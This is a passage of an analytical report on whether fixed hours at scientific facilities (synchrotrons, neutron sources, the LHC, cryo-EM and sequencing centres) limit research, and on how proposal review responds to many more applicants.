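Other synchrotrons are now going through the same process, and a closure at one sends users to others. MAX IV's annual summary, *2024*, notes that upgrades at other facilities were helping to draw international users to Lund. The Advanced Light Source (ALS) will close for its own upgrade from mid-2027. ALS has no room for extra beamlines, so new ones must replace old ones, and it has decided not to bring back some of its present stations. One of these is on beamline 10.0.1, where applicants received the smallest share of the time they requested.

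Facilities can also cut beam time to save money, even when the ring works well. The ESRF is withdrawing two beamlines from public use and halving the time on two others to save €5 million a year (ESRF, *Important Update*, 2025).

### Europe's shrinking neutron supply

The European Neutron Scattering Association (ENSA), which represents neutron users, argues that brighter sources cannot make up for lost beam days. ENSA (2025) cites an analysis of SINQ, a Swiss neutron source, where users took on new problems with improved instruments instead of repeating old experiments faster. It adds that many samples change at their own pace, as when cells grow or molecules reach equilibrium. ENSA has an obvious interest in more beam days, but the ESRF's unchanged average of 14.4 shifts supports its argument.

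Eight national neutron sources in Europe have closed in about two decades, by ENSA's count. Three reactors near Paris, in Berlin and outside Oslo shut in 2019 alone, according to ILL's *With close of research reactors, landscape is shifting*. Schreyer, Merkel and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Neutron Science in Europe* that closures had reduced European capacity to about 80 per cent of its 2019 level, and that it would fall to 60 per cent when the ILL closes, probably in the 2030s.

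Europe's main replacement is the European Spallation Source in Lund, which fires protons at a metal target. When fully operational it will be the most powerful neutron source in the world, but Schreyer and colleagues expected it to provide less than half of the ILL's capacity at first. By their figures, the ILL provided about 20 per cent of Europe's capacity in 2019. If the new source were still at its initial capacity when the ILL closed, Europe would have less than 70 per cent of what it had in 2019, even without any other losses. In 2019 the ILL expected the new source to open to users in 2023, but in 2025 ESS, the organisation building it, was still testing the accelerator and preparing the first instruments.

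The surviving sources do not all run at full capacity. For two years ISIS, the UK's neutron source, has run four of its five possible operating cycles a year to save money, and ISIS (2026) warns of further cuts. Li reports that the head of the UK's research funding agency expects ISIS to fall from 80 to 66 per cent of full running time.

ENSA warns that lost capacity first crowds instruments and lengthens waits, and eventually reduces the number of users. The oversubscription factor could then fall back towards 2 because researchers have stopped applying to use neutrons. There is little sign of this yet at the ILL, which received 575 proposals in the first call of 2026, 12 per cent more than a year earlier (ILL, 2026).

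## Particle colliders and the limit on recorded collisions

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, collides protons. A large collaboration runs each of its four main detectors, and all the members share the data instead of applying for hours. *Final collisions, new horizons* (Pralavorio, 2026) puts the collaborations' output at about 4,500 peer-reviewed papers.

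An oversubscription factor would therefore mean little here. Three quantities limit what physicists can learn: how many collisions the LHC produces, how many of them the detectors record, and how much energy each collision has. Having ten times as many physicists would not directly raise any of the three. None of them will rise before 2030 either, because CERN switched the LHC off in June 2026 for a four-year upgrade. Until then, physicists can learn more from the LHC only by studying collisions that the detectors have already recorded.

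### Collisions produced

Physicists measure a collider's output by its luminosity. Brüning and Zerlauth (2025), in *LHC operation and the High-Luminosity LHC upgrade project*, define instantaneous luminosity as the quantity that, multiplied by the cross-section of a process, gives the number of times the process occurs each second. The cross-section expresses how likely the process is, in units of area. Integrated luminosity is the total over time, so:

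expected number of events = cross-section × integrated luminosity

The usual unit of integrated luminosity is the inverse femtobarn. A process with a cross-section of one femtobarn occurs once, on average, for each inverse femtobarn of data. One inverse femtobarn corresponds to about 100 trillion proton collisions, according to CERN's *About the High-Luminosity LHC*. ATLAS and CMS, the two general-purpose detectors, had each received 540 inverse femtobarns when collisions ended.

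Even this much data contains few of the rarest events. The LHC has made about 55 million Higgs bosons, or roughly one for every two billion collisions. Pairs of Higgs bosons, which would reveal how strongly the particle interacts with itself, are about a thousand times rarer, as Vourliotis (2026) notes in *Searches for Resonant and Nonresonant Multi-Higgs Production in ATLAS and CMS*. That implies only about 55,000 pairs among far more common events that look similar. ATLAS and CMS have not yet observed these pairs. Their best combined result limits the rate of pair production to less than 2.5 times the predicted rate.

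Better operation could raise output somewhat. From 2016 to 2018, the LHC produced collisions for almost half of the time scheduled for intense proton beams. Equipment failures took about a quarter, and routine steps such as injecting and accelerating the beams took the rest. If CERN had eliminated every failure and divided the recovered time between collisions and routine steps in the same proportions, the LHC would have produced about a third more collisions.

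### Collisions recorded

Bunches of protons cross inside each detector up to 40 million times a second. In the latest run, each crossing produced about 60 collisions, according to CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026). The detectors generate far too much data to store, so each has a trigger, a system that keeps the data from a tiny share of crossings and discards the rest within moments. Physicists call the record of one crossing an event.

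ATLAS selects events in two stages. During the 2015–2018 run, custom electronics cut the rate to below 100,000 events a second, and software then cut it to about 1,000 (ATLAS Collaboration, 2024, *Measurement of off-shell Higgs boson production*). ATLAS therefore kept about one crossing in 40,000.

Most of the discarded crossings contain only common, well-understood processes, so physicists have not lost 99.99 per cent of the science. But they design most triggers around particles they expect, so they may be discarding events that nobody thought to look for. Vami (2026), in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*, points out that nobody can recover a rejected event. Those events will be missing from the archive however many AI researchers later study it. Each new trigger also has to fit within the limited rate at which the first stage can pass on events, so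 physicists within a collaboration compete for a share of that rate rather than for hours.

CMS now runs two machine-learning triggers that select unusual collisions. They learn what ordinary collisions look like from randomly chosen crossings, then give high scores to collisions that differ. In 2024 they selected more than four billion events. The events that no other trigger would have kept used less than 1 per cent of the first stage's capacity. The triggers therefore widen the search with little extra capacity, but their scientific value is still unknown because CMS has yet to search these events for new particles.

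The gain is easier to measure when physicists know which collisions they want to record. CMS is developing a machine-learning trigger for the upgraded LHC that should select roughly 15 per cent more of the Higgs pairs that decay into four bottom quarks (Giacalone, 2026, *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation*).

### What more data are worth

When physicists expect to count N events, the actual count typically differs from N by about √N through chance. This difference is about 10, or 10 per cent, when N is 100, and about 20, or 5 per cent, when N is 400. The relative uncertainty is therefore proportional to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times the data.

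By the same rule, if a new analysis method cut the random uncertainty by 20 per cent, physicists would need 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as much data to match it with the old method.

Under the square-root rule, each year at a constant collision rate also reduces the random error by less than the year before. The design report *High Luminosity Large Hadron Collider HL-LHC* (2017) projected that, without an upgrade, halving the error after 2020 would take more than ten years. It would take even longer now. Each detector has 540 inverse femtobarns of data and would need another 1,620 to halve the error. The LHC delivered 355 to CMS over the latest four-year run, or about 89 a year, according to CMS (2026). At that rate, collecting the additional data would take about 18 years.

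Better analysis, by contrast, becomes more valuable as data accumulate, because physicists can apply it to everything they have recorded. If a method is as useful as having 1.56 times the data, applying it to the present archive is equivalent to adding about 300 inverse femtobarns, which would take more than three years of running to collect.

### Measured gains from machine learning

One of the largest gains came from reanalysing old data. Most Higgs bosons have a mass close to 125 GeV (a unit physicists use for particle masses), but about 15 per cent are far heavier, which quantum mechanics allows. Comparing the numbers of the two kinds gives an indirect measure of the Higgs boson's lifetime. The heavy ones are hard to count because they interfere, as waves do, with other processes that produce the same particles, so physicists cannot simply subtract the background from the total.

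ATLAS's *Cracking open the Higgs shell* (2024) explains how the collaboration dealt with this. The collaboration's earlier analysis used a neural network to separate signal from background and then sorted the events into a histogram, so every event in a bin counted the same. For the new analysis, physicists trained many networks on simulated collisions to estimate how much more likely each event is under one hypothesis than another.

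Both analyses used the same events from 2015–2018, but the new one raised the expected significance of the signal from 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. Particle physicists usually require 5 to claim a discovery. By the square-root rule, the old method would have needed nearly seven times as much data, or (1.3/0.5)², to match the new one. This estimate is rough because both figures are rounded and the rule doesn't hold exactly when there is interference. The observed significance was 2.5 standard deviations, but part of that was luck, so the expected values are a fairer comparison.

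Few other measurements are likely to gain as much, because the old method was poorly suited to interference. An ideal version of the new method would use all the relevant information in the events, so adding researchers could not produce another sevenfold gain on the same measurement.

Jet tagging helps a wider range of studies. A Higgs boson decays most often into two bottom quarks, each of which produces a narrow spray of particles called a jet. Particles containing a bottom quark typically travel a few millimetres or more before they decay, so some tracks in the jet start slightly away from the collision point. ATLAS trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to recognise these jets from their tracks. When the transformer and its predecessor were both set to keep 70 per cent of bottom-quark jets, the transformer was 3.5 times better at rejecting jets from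 charm quarks and 1.8 times better at rejecting those from lighter particles. ATLAS measured these gains in real collisions, and *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025) projects that they will make some searches, including the one for Higgs pairs, up to 30 per cent more sensitive, an improvement that would otherwise require up to 1.7 times the data.

Giacalone reports that ATLAS used the same approach to train a tagger about seven times larger, on 7.7 billion jets, and again improved its rejection of charm-quark jets, by a factor of up to 1.8. ATLAS found no sign that the approach was close to its limit.

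Forecasts for detecting Higgs pairs show the combined effect of such improvements. For the 2020 update of Europe's particle physics strategy, ATLAS and CMS projected a combined significance of 4 standard deviations with 3,000 inverse femtobarns of data each. In *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (2025), they projected 7.2 for the same amount of data and credited better analysis techniques, including jet tagging with deep learning. Under the square-root rule, achieving that increase with data alone would take about 3.2 times as much. Increasing the data from 2,000 to 3,000 inverse femtobarns raises the projected significance by only 20 per cent, close to the 22 per cent that the rule predicts. These are forecasts, and the collaborations do not separate the contribution of machine learning from that of other improvements. Still, a few years of work by physicists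 raised the expected significance more than a 50 per cent increase in collisions would have. This is strong evidence against the premise that researchers cannot substitute for facility hours.

Extra researchers could also look for more kinds of particles. Vami describes a CMS search that used five anomaly-detection methods to find unusual jets. For one hypothetical particle, it could discover a signal 6.4 times weaker than the weakest that a general search could discover. A search designed for a particular particle was still more sensitive than any of the five methods. But for most of the possibilities CMS considered, nobody had done a dedicated search in that mass range. AI researchers could presumably do thousands of these dedicated searches.

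But more searches also produce more false alarms. Chance alone produces an excess of 3 standard deviations about once in 740 independent searches, so 10,000 searches would produce about 13 of them. Physicists would need new collisions to find out whether any given excess was real. A large increase in researchers could therefore make new collisions more valuable, even as the researchers learned more from the old ones.

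### What analysis cannot supply

No analysis can produce a particle that is too heavy for the collider to make. The LHC's collision energy depends on the size of its tunnel and the strength of the magnets that bend its beams. CERN designed it for 14 TeV, but the latest run reached 13.6. At the higher currents needed for 14 TeV, the magnets sometimes lose their superconductivity while operators are preparing them for use, and each recovery takes 8 to 12 hours, so CERN chose a slightly lower energy. The upgrade is meant to reach only the original 14 TeV. Each proton's quarks and gluons also share its energy, so a collision between two of these particles has much less than the full amount.

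Precise measurements can sometimes reveal a heavier particle indirectly, through its effect on how known particles behave. However, several theories might explain the same effect, and physicists would need a more energetic machine, such as the later stage of the proposed Future Circular Collider, to produce the particle itself.

Physicists also face systematic errors, such as a slightly wrong energy calibration or an inaccurate theoretical prediction, which affect many events in the same direction. Collecting more events doesn't automatically reduce them. Vourliotis gives the random and systematic errors separately for an ATLAS search for Higgs pairs, in which the measured rate was 0.9 times the prediction. The upward random error was 1.3 and the systematic error 0.6, which combine as √(1.3² + 0.6²) to about 1.4. Ten times the data would cut the random error to about 0.4. If the systematic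 error stayed the same, the total would fall by half, to about 0.7, whereas under the square-root rule alone it would fall to less than a third of its original size.

Random error still dominates the search for Higgs pairs. But for most of the Higgs boson's interactions with other particles, ATLAS and CMS expect theoretical uncertainty to be the largest source of error by the end of the upgraded LHC's life, even assuming that theorists halve much of it. Theorists need computers and time to improve their predictions, but they don't need the collider's beam. More researchers could therefore help to remove one of the main limits on what physicists can learn from the collisions. Calibration errors are harder to reduce by thought alone, because physicists measure many of them using collisions.

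### The high-luminosity upgrade

CERN is replacing more than 1.2 kilometres of the LHC with equipment that will squeeze the beams more tightly and tilt the bunches so they overlap better. It expects first beam in June 2030, according to its *Longer term LHC schedule* (2024). In the 2017 design report, the long shutdown was due to end in 2025. The table compares the LHC's record up to the shutdown with CERN's goals for the upgraded machine.

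| | LHC to mid-2026 | Upgraded LHC |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per crossing | about 60 in the latest run | about 200 |
| Inverse femtobarns per year | about 89 in the latest run | more than 250 |
| Total inverse femtobarns | about 540 | 3,000 to 4,000 |
| Higgs bosons produced | about 55 million | about 380 million |
| Collision energy | up to 13.6 TeV | 14 TeV |

If physicists collect 250 inverse femtobarns of data a year, they would halve today's random error after about six and a half years of running, in late 2036 or early 2037. Collecting six times the present data would reduce the error to about 41 per cent of its current size, but it would take a four-year closure and about 12 years of operation.

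The extra collisions will also be harder to use. Each crossing will produce about 200 collisions, so their tracks will overlap more, and software will have to work out which particles came from which collision. ATLAS and CMS are rebuilding large parts of their detectors and triggers to handle this. *The Future of High-Energy Collider Physics* (2018) adds that physicists will benefit fully from the extra data only if systematic errors shrink along with random ones.

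### Smaller beams with slots to win

Groups compete for time on CERN's smaller beam lines. In the North Area, an older accelerator sends protons into fixed targets to supply many separate experiments. At ISOLDE, nuclear physicists study rare isotopes, and a shift given to one team is unavailable to others, as at a synchrotron beamline. Engineers who build detectors also need time in a test beam, where they expose a prototype to known particles and check its response.

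None of these groups can currently get beam at CERN. The smaller accelerators ran until the end of August 2026, and CERN plans to restart them gradually from mid-2028, according to *The road to HiLumi* (2026). A team that used AI to design a better detector this winter would have to test it at another laboratory or wait at least a year and a half. ISOLDE should produce more of its rare isotopes when it reopens, because CERN is raising the energy of its proton beam from 1.4 to 2 GeV.

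## Cryo-electron microscopes and sequencing centres

A university can order a cryo-electron microscope or a DNA sequencer from a manufacturer, unlike a facility such as the LHC. The claim that facility hours are a fixed bottleneck on research is very strong if it holds even for these machines. Otherwise, it applies to fewer fields than it first appears to.

The output of cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) has grown. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of molecular structures, released 216 structures from electron microscopy in 2015, 2,386 in 2020 and 7,240 in 2025, according to RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics*. The Electron Microscopy Data Bank (EMDB), which holds the three-dimensional maps from which researchers build these structures, released 10,000 maps in 2025, as many as in its first 17 years (Flatt 2026, *EMDB Surpasses 10,000 Entries in a Year*). By contrast, the number of shifts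 granted by the ESRF synchrotron fell slightly between 2017 and 2023.

### From protein to structure

Researchers usually start with a purified protein. They put a drop of it on a grid, a tiny metal mesh that carries a perforated film, and freeze it so fast that the water becomes a glassy solid instead of forming crystals. The ice should be less than 50 nanometres thick, according to *EasyGrid* (2026), and the proteins in it should be intact.

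Researchers then screen the grids, checking under a microscope for thin ice and evenly spread proteins that face in many directions. If they don't find these, they change the protein concentration, the salt or the way they blot the drop, then freeze another grid.

Once researchers have a good grid, they can collect data. The microscope maps the whole grid, and the operator or the software picks promising squares and then holes within them. At each hole the camera records a short movie so that software can correct for the sample's slight movement under the beam. Each movie counts as one image.

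Software then finds the individual proteins, sorts them by view, discards the bad ones, which may be most of them, and combines the rest into a map. At Montana State University, researchers started with 19 million candidate particles of one bacterial protein and used 2.1 million in the final map (Gauvin, Findlay and colleagues, 2026, *A cost-effective 200 kV cryo-EM core facility*). That map had a resolution of 2.6 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, and a smaller number means finer detail. Researchers can usually begin to place atoms at 3 to 4 Å.

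### What a microscope costs and how long users wait

The best microscopes accelerate electrons through 300 kilovolts. One costs about $5–7 million, according to the trade magazine *Cold Facts*. *Cryo-electron microscopy* (2019) estimated that a facility with one of these microscopes and a smaller one for developing projects would cost at least £6 million to set up and £500,000 a year to run.

National centres spend more per microscope because they also train users and help them with samples. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded $128 million to establish three centres, in New York, at Stanford and in the Pacific Northwest (NCCAT's *NIH funds three national cryo-EM service centers and training development*). The north-western centre has four 300 kV microscopes and received $7.3 million in 2024 (NIH's *Pacific Northwest Center for Cryo-EM*, 2024), or about $1.8 million per microscope.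 Academic users pay nothing.

Applicants to the Stanford and New York cryo-EM centres also wait less time for a decision than synchrotron users do. The Stanford centre takes applications every month and usually reviews them within two to three weeks (S2C2, *User Access*). The New York centre has four deadlines a year and sends applicants their scores four to six weeks after each one (Zimanyi, 2026, *An introduction to national cryoEM center resources*). Successful applicants at both centres then wait for a slot.

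Britain's national centre is the Electron Bio-Imaging Centre (eBIC), at the Diamond Light Source synchrotron in Oxfordshire. In 2017 it typically accepted the top 30 to 50 per cent of applications for single sessions and took about three months to process them, according to Siebert (2017). It now reviews these applications as they arrive and offers each successful team 48 hours at the earliest convenient date (Diamond Light Source's *eBIC*). Block allocation groups, which work as they do at synchrotrons, can apply twice a year for time spread over two years.

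An oversubscription factor is calculated from a single call for proposals, so it does not suit centres that accept applications continuously, but there is other evidence that demand exceeds supply. Flaig, of Diamond, reported that eBIC was still oversubscribed after it had grown to five 300 kV microscopes. This may be out of date, because the centre had produced only about 70 papers when he wrote. More recently, Pathirage, Dutta and colleagues wrote in *An integrated workflow for structural virology with a 100 keV electron microscope* (2025) that access to 300 kV microscopes falls far short of demand. They were describing the benefits of a cheaper microscope, and some of them work for the company that makes it.

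The University of California, Los Angeles cut the hourly rate for its own academics on an older 300 kV microscope from $70 to $55 until the end of October 2026 (UCLA's *Titan Krios*). A facility with a long queue would have little reason to cut its rate. Microscope time seems to be scarce at some places and available at others, as one would expect when dozens of institutions own the machines.

### More images from each microscope

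Each microscope also produces far more images than it used to. In eBIC's first year, from July 2015, a 48-hour session produced about 2,200 or 2,650 images, depending on the camera (Clare, Siebert and colleagues, 2017, in *Electron Bio-Imaging Centre (eBIC)*). Users now commonly collect about 20,000 in the same time. The table converts these and other figures to daily rates. The US National Cancer Institute's figures come from Nissley (2024), in *The National Cryo-EM Program (NCEP)*.

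| Facility | Voltage | Period | Images per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBIC | 300 kV | 2015–16 | 1,100–1,300 |
| National Cancer Institute | 300 kV | 2024 | 3,500–5,000 |
| eBIC | 300 kV | current | about 10,000 |
| Pacific Northwest centre | 300 kV | current | 2,000–18,000 |
| Montana State University | 200 kV | current | 6,000–10,000 |

Much of the gain in imaging speed comes from faster cameras. Operators now also steer the beam from hole to hole instead of moving the grid each time, and newer microscopes can take several images in each hole.

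eBIC had one 300 kV microscope open to users in its first year and now has four for academics. If each runs for as many days as the first one did, the centre can collect about 30 times as many images. That is about five doublings in roughly a decade, of which about three come from faster collection and two from buying microscopes.

However, the number of structures does not rise in proportion to the number of images. Gauvin and colleagues note that resolution often improves only with the logarithm of the number of particles, so each doubling of the data adds about the same improvement. Large datasets are most useful when a sample contains several forms of a molecule. The Montana group obtained eight high-resolution structures from one mixture of ribosomes, the machines that make proteins in cells.

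### Samples, skills or microscope time

By October 2024 the National Cancer Institute's facility had run 1,300 microscope sessions for outside researchers, who had deposited just over 240 structures. That is about one structure for every five sessions, or for roughly every ten days of microscope time.

An easy protein needs much less microscope time. Thermo Fisher, the main manufacturer, says that one of its 200 kV microscopes produced a 1.9 Å structure of the enzyme aldolase from 12 hours of images (Buntz (2026), in *How Thermo Fisher's Glacios 3 aims to broaden access to cryo-EM*). Manufacturers choose easy proteins for demonstrations, and some of the institute's users had presumably not yet published. Even so, the gap between half a day and ten days suggests that poor samples use up a lot of microscope time. If better samples doubled the share of sessions that led to a structure, output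 would rise as much as if the number of microscopes doubled.

People who run these facilities mostly agree that sample preparation is a serious limit. NIH's *National Centers for Cryoelectron Microscopy (R24 Clinical Trial Not Allowed)* (2023) describes it as trial and error that takes intuition and skill, and *EasyGrid* (2026) still calls it a limiting factor. eBIC offers no screening for academic users, and its applicants must include an image of their particles in ice and a preliminary analysis, so researchers whose samples aren't ready never enter the queue. Application counts therefore leave out an unknown part of the demand for cryo-EM.

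The main limit depends on the user. Nissley divides users into groups experienced in the technique, structural biologists from neighbouring fields, and biologists from outside structural biology. The experienced groups have too little access to the best microscopes. The other two need training, and the last group also needs help with everything from purifying the protein to interpreting the structure. Across the field, a shortage of good samples probably now limits output more than a shortage of microscope time, but the evidence for this is practitioners' judgement and one rough calculation.

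The shortage of trained staff seems the easiest of these limits to relax. Pathirage and colleagues report that beginners in their laboratory at Duke University could run a microscope independently after about a month of regular practice. The laboratory employs no dedicated microscopist, and its 14 trained users share the maintenance.

AI researchers could help with part of the sample problem by designing more stable versions of a protein, choosing which conditions to try next and analysing the images. But a person or a robot still has to make the protein and freeze the grid. The EasyGrid robot dispenses the sample, freezes it and checks the thickness of the ice, so it can test many conditions systematically. A laboratory that wanted to make good use of ten times as many AI researchers would probably buy machines like this before another 300 kV microscope.

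### What cheaper microscopes change

Lower-voltage microscopes have improved a great deal. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers reported only three non-viral structures at better than 3 Å from 200 kV microscopes. By February 2026, the Protein Data Bank held 439, excluding the highly symmetrical shells typical of viruses. *Atomic resolution cryo-EM at 200 keV* (2026) reports atomic resolution (1.2 Å or better).

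Montana State University spent $3.46 million on its cryo-EM facility. This included a 200 kV microscope, a second-hand one for simpler work and three years of service, but not building work. The facility serves about 25 academic users a year, first come, first served, with no committee ranking their proposals. They wait between a few days and two weeks. This is probably the best evidence against a fixed bottleneck in cryo-EM, since a fairly ordinary university avoided long waits by buying its own microscopes.

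A 100 kV microscope costs about $1–2 million. Duke put one in a protein laboratory, where researchers screen grids in the morning and collect data overnight. With a good camera, it produced a 3.86 Å map of the spike protein of a common-cold coronavirus, which was clear enough for an atomic model. A 300 kV microscope still gave a better map. Researchers can also upgrade older machines. *High-resolution cryo-EM using a common LaB6 120-keV electron microscope* (2025) describes a standard 120 kV model that, with a new detector, reached 2.65 Å on an easy protein.

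The cheaper microscopes can't do everything the expensive ones can. Their slower electrons scatter more in thick ice, which weakens the signal, so users need thinner samples. This is a particular problem in tomography. Researchers tilt a sample, such as a slice of a cell, to image it from many angles, and tilting lengthens the electrons' path through it. Duke's microscope cannot do tomography at all. But researchers can still use a cheap local microscope to reject grids that they would otherwise have to test on a 300 kV machine.

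### Sequencing

The same change happened earlier in DNA sequencing and went much further. The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, relied on about 20 centres in six countries, and five large ones did most of the sequencing.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in September 2001, $3 million in January 2008, $1,250 in October 2015 and $525 in May 2022. These estimates include labour and machines but not interpreting the result. Sequencing machines also became faster. In 2014 Illumina, the largest manufacturer, began selling sets of ten that could together read about 18,000 human genomes a year. A single machine of the model it announced in 2022 could read more than 20,000 a year and had a list price of just over $1 million.

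Most researchers now send samples for sequencing to a company or a core facility at their own university and pay for each one. They may wait for enough other samples to fill a run, but no committee judges the merit of their research. Some centres still hold competitions. The Joint Genome Institute in California, a Department of Energy user facility, invites proposals for free sequencing and analysis. Applicants compete for the institute's money and staff at least as much as for its machines, since those it rejects can pay for sequencing elsewhere.

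Large health studies are now limited less by sequencing capacity than by the time it takes to recruit and follow volunteers. UK Biobank recruited half a million people between 2006 and 2010 and released whole genomes for about 490,000 of them in 2023. Twenty-five of Illumina's 2022 machines could sequence all of those genomes again within a year. Recruiting another half a million people, obtaining their consent and blood samples, and collecting more than a decade of health records for each would take much longer. Some of that time is unavoidable, because a study of who develops dementia must follow participants until some of them develop it.

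Interpreting the data is the other large limit. In a pilot study for Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project, published in 2021, sequencing led to a diagnosis for about a quarter of patients with suspected rare diseases. For many of the rest, the relevant variant was probably in the data, but nobody could recognise it. Extra AI researchers could help identify such variants without new samples, though confirming that a variant causes a disease often takes laboratory work or a second patient with the same variant.

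### Capacity bought in units and capacity built whole

Cryo-electron microscopes and sequencers can be bought one at a time, unlike the parts of a collider, which are useful only once the whole machine is built. A funder with 5 per cent more money can buy 5 per cent more sequencers and use each one as soon as it arrives, but 5 per cent of the money for a collider adds no capacity until somebody provides the rest. Sequencing and microscope capacity can therefore follow demand fairly closely, while collider capacity grows in large, rare steps.

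A new cryo-electron microscope takes one to two years to bring into use. Thermo Fisher says it needs nine months to a year to build one, and that going from purchase to use can take about a year and a half. Actual purchases roughly fit this estimate. Diamond's order for eBIC became public in June 2014 (Labmate Online, *Diamond Light Source Places cryo-EM Workflow Order with FE*, 2014), and the first outside users collected data in July 2015. Montana State ordered its microscope in 2019 and installed it in early 2021, after the pandemic delayed the building work. Duke received its 100 kV microscope in January 2023 and had it running in September.

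The cost is also modest by the standards of big science. The NIH required each of the three national centres to have at least four 300 kV microscopes. Doubling that minimum would take twelve more, which would cost about $60–84 million at the prices reported in Cold Facts, plus perhaps $20 million a year to run.

Very few companies make cryo-electron microscopes, so if every university ordered one in the same year, universities would wait for delivery instead of for time at a facility. A tenfold increase in capacity would take longer than the 18 months a single buyer expects, because the manufacturers would have to expand first.

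The table places the main types of facility on this scale, from the easiest to expand to the hardest.

| Facility | Smallest useful addition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequencing centre | One machine | Universities and companies buy their own |
| Cryo-EM centre | One microscope | One to two years from order to use |
| Small telescope | One telescope | Some institutes keep telescopes for their own members |
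| Synchrotron | One beamline, until the ring is full | The ESRF grew from 15 beamlines to 46, but ALS has no room for more |
| Neutron source | One instrument, but only while the source runs | The ILL feeds more than 40 instruments from one reactor |
| Large telescope | A new instrument or a whole telescope | Record demand cannot put a second Webb in orbit within a year |
| Collider | A major upgrade or a whole machine | The LHC is closed for four years to raise its collision rate |

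Synchrotrons and neutron sources fall in the middle because they combine both kinds of capacity. While a ring has free space, its owner can add beamlines one at a time, much as a university adds microscopes. Once the ring is full, as at ALS, adding more beamlines requires a new ring. A neutron source can also lose capacity abruptly, because all its instruments stop when the reactor closes.

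## What more applicants do to a fixed number of hours

If ten times as many researchers apply to a facility with a fixed number of hours, its committee has to reject far more proposals. Writing and reviewing the extra proposals takes time. But the committee also has more to choose from, so the projects it accepts may be better. How much better depends largely on whether reviewers can recognise the best proposals, and the evidence on that is not very encouraging.

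### Why submissions grow faster than ideas

Teams often resubmit rejected proposals, so each call attracts old ideas as well as new ones. Let n be the number of new proposals in each round, c the number the committee accepts, and r the share of rejected proposals that teams resubmit in the next round. If S is the total number of submissions, the committee rejects S − c of them and r(S − c) come back. Once the numbers settle down:

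S = n + r(S − c), so S = (n − rc)/(1 − r)

Suppose a facility accepts 100 proposals a round and half of the rejected applicants resubmit. With 200 new proposals a round, it receives 300 submissions. If the number of new proposals doubles to 400, submissions rise to 700, because more rejections lead to more resubmissions. The acceptance rate falls from 33 to 14 per cent, but the facility still accepts 100 projects. With 2,000 new proposals, ten times the original number, submissions rise 13-fold to 3,900.

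When new proposals double, submissions keep rising for several rounds. The facility receives 500 in the first round, 600 in the second and 650 in the third. A facility could therefore report record demand for years after a single increase in the number of applicants.

Submissions can also double without any increase in new proposals. If teams still write 200 new proposals a round but resubmit 80 per cent of rejected ones instead of 50, submissions rise from 300 to 600. AI could cause such an increase, since it makes rejected proposals much easier to revise. Poor odds could reduce resubmissions if teams give up sooner.

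The acceptance rate understates an idea's chance of eventually getting time. In the original example, the facility accepts a third of submissions in each round, but half of all ideas eventually get time. After the doubling, the acceptance rate is 14 per cent, but a quarter of ideas eventually get time.

### What a committee gains from a wider choice

In the simplest model of selection, the quality of proposals follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) and the committee accepts the best. If it accepts 1 in 10, the average accepted proposal is 1.76 standard deviations better than the average submission. If it accepts 1 in 100, the difference is 2.67 standard deviations. In general, the difference is φ(z)/p, where p is the share accepted, z is the cutoff in standard deviations above the mean, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff.

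Reviewers see only the written proposal, and their scores contain errors. The gain from selecting proposals is proportional to the correlation between review scores and true quality, which is 1 if reviewers are perfect and 0 if their scores are worthless. The table shows how much better the average accepted proposal is than the average submission, in standard deviations.

| Share accepted | Perfect review | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.3 |
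|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.80 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.37 | 1.68 | 1.01 |

A tenfold increase in proposals raises the quality of the accepted projects even though the hours stay the same. But a second tenfold increase adds less than the first, and imperfect review reduces both gains.

The value of these gains depends on how much proposals differ. If one standard deviation is 20 per cent of the value of an average proposal, and review scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality, accepting 1 in 100 proposals instead of 1 in 10 makes the average accepted project about 8 per cent more valuable. If one standard deviation is 50 per cent, the improvement is about 16 per cent. Nobody has measured this spread well, but if most rejected proposals are nearly as good as the accepted ones, as De Becker's rule of thumb suggests, the improvement is closer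 to 8 per cent.

### How well reviewers recognise good proposals

The best data on how much reviewers agree come from the ALMA radio array. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) analyses more than 20,000 proposals from 13 cycles. Since 2022, nearly all applicants have had to supply a reviewer from their own team. Each reviewer ranks ten proposals from other teams, and each proposal gets ten reviews.

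When two reviewers had ranked the same pair of proposals, they agreed on which was better only 56 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. About 26 per cent of proposals received the best possible rank from one reviewer and the worst from another. If all reviewers had ranked at random, the figure would have been about 41 per cent.

When members of ALMA's earlier expert panels scored proposals separately, they agreed about as rarely as applicants who review proposals do. After discussion, their agreement rose to between 63 and 71 per cent. The increase does not prove that discussion made them more accurate, since people who have heard each other's opinions will agree more often even if the most confident of them is wrong.

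Averaging many reviews makes scores much more reliable. If scores follow a normal distribution, two reviewers agree on which of two applications is better with probability 1/2 + arcsin(k)/π, where k is the correlation between their scores. Agreement of 56 to 57 per cent implies that k is about 0.2. The average of m reviews then has a correlation of √(mk/(1 + (m − 1)k)) with the average that an unlimited number of reviewers would give. This correlation is about 0.45 for one reviewer, 0.65 for three and 0.85 for ten.

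These figures are probably upper limits on how well review scores track scientific value, because reviewers can share a mistake. Measuring how well they track it requires comparing the scores with what the accepted projects later produced. Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* for three instruments at the Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee, where at most three experts review each proposal.

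Ding and colleagues also had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, choose the better proposal in every pair of these proposals from the same cycle. They then turned the choices into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength s and assumes that proposal i beats proposal j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). Across 20 cycles, the correlation between Gemini's ranking and the experts' was usually around 0.6, but ranged from 0.2 to 0.8.

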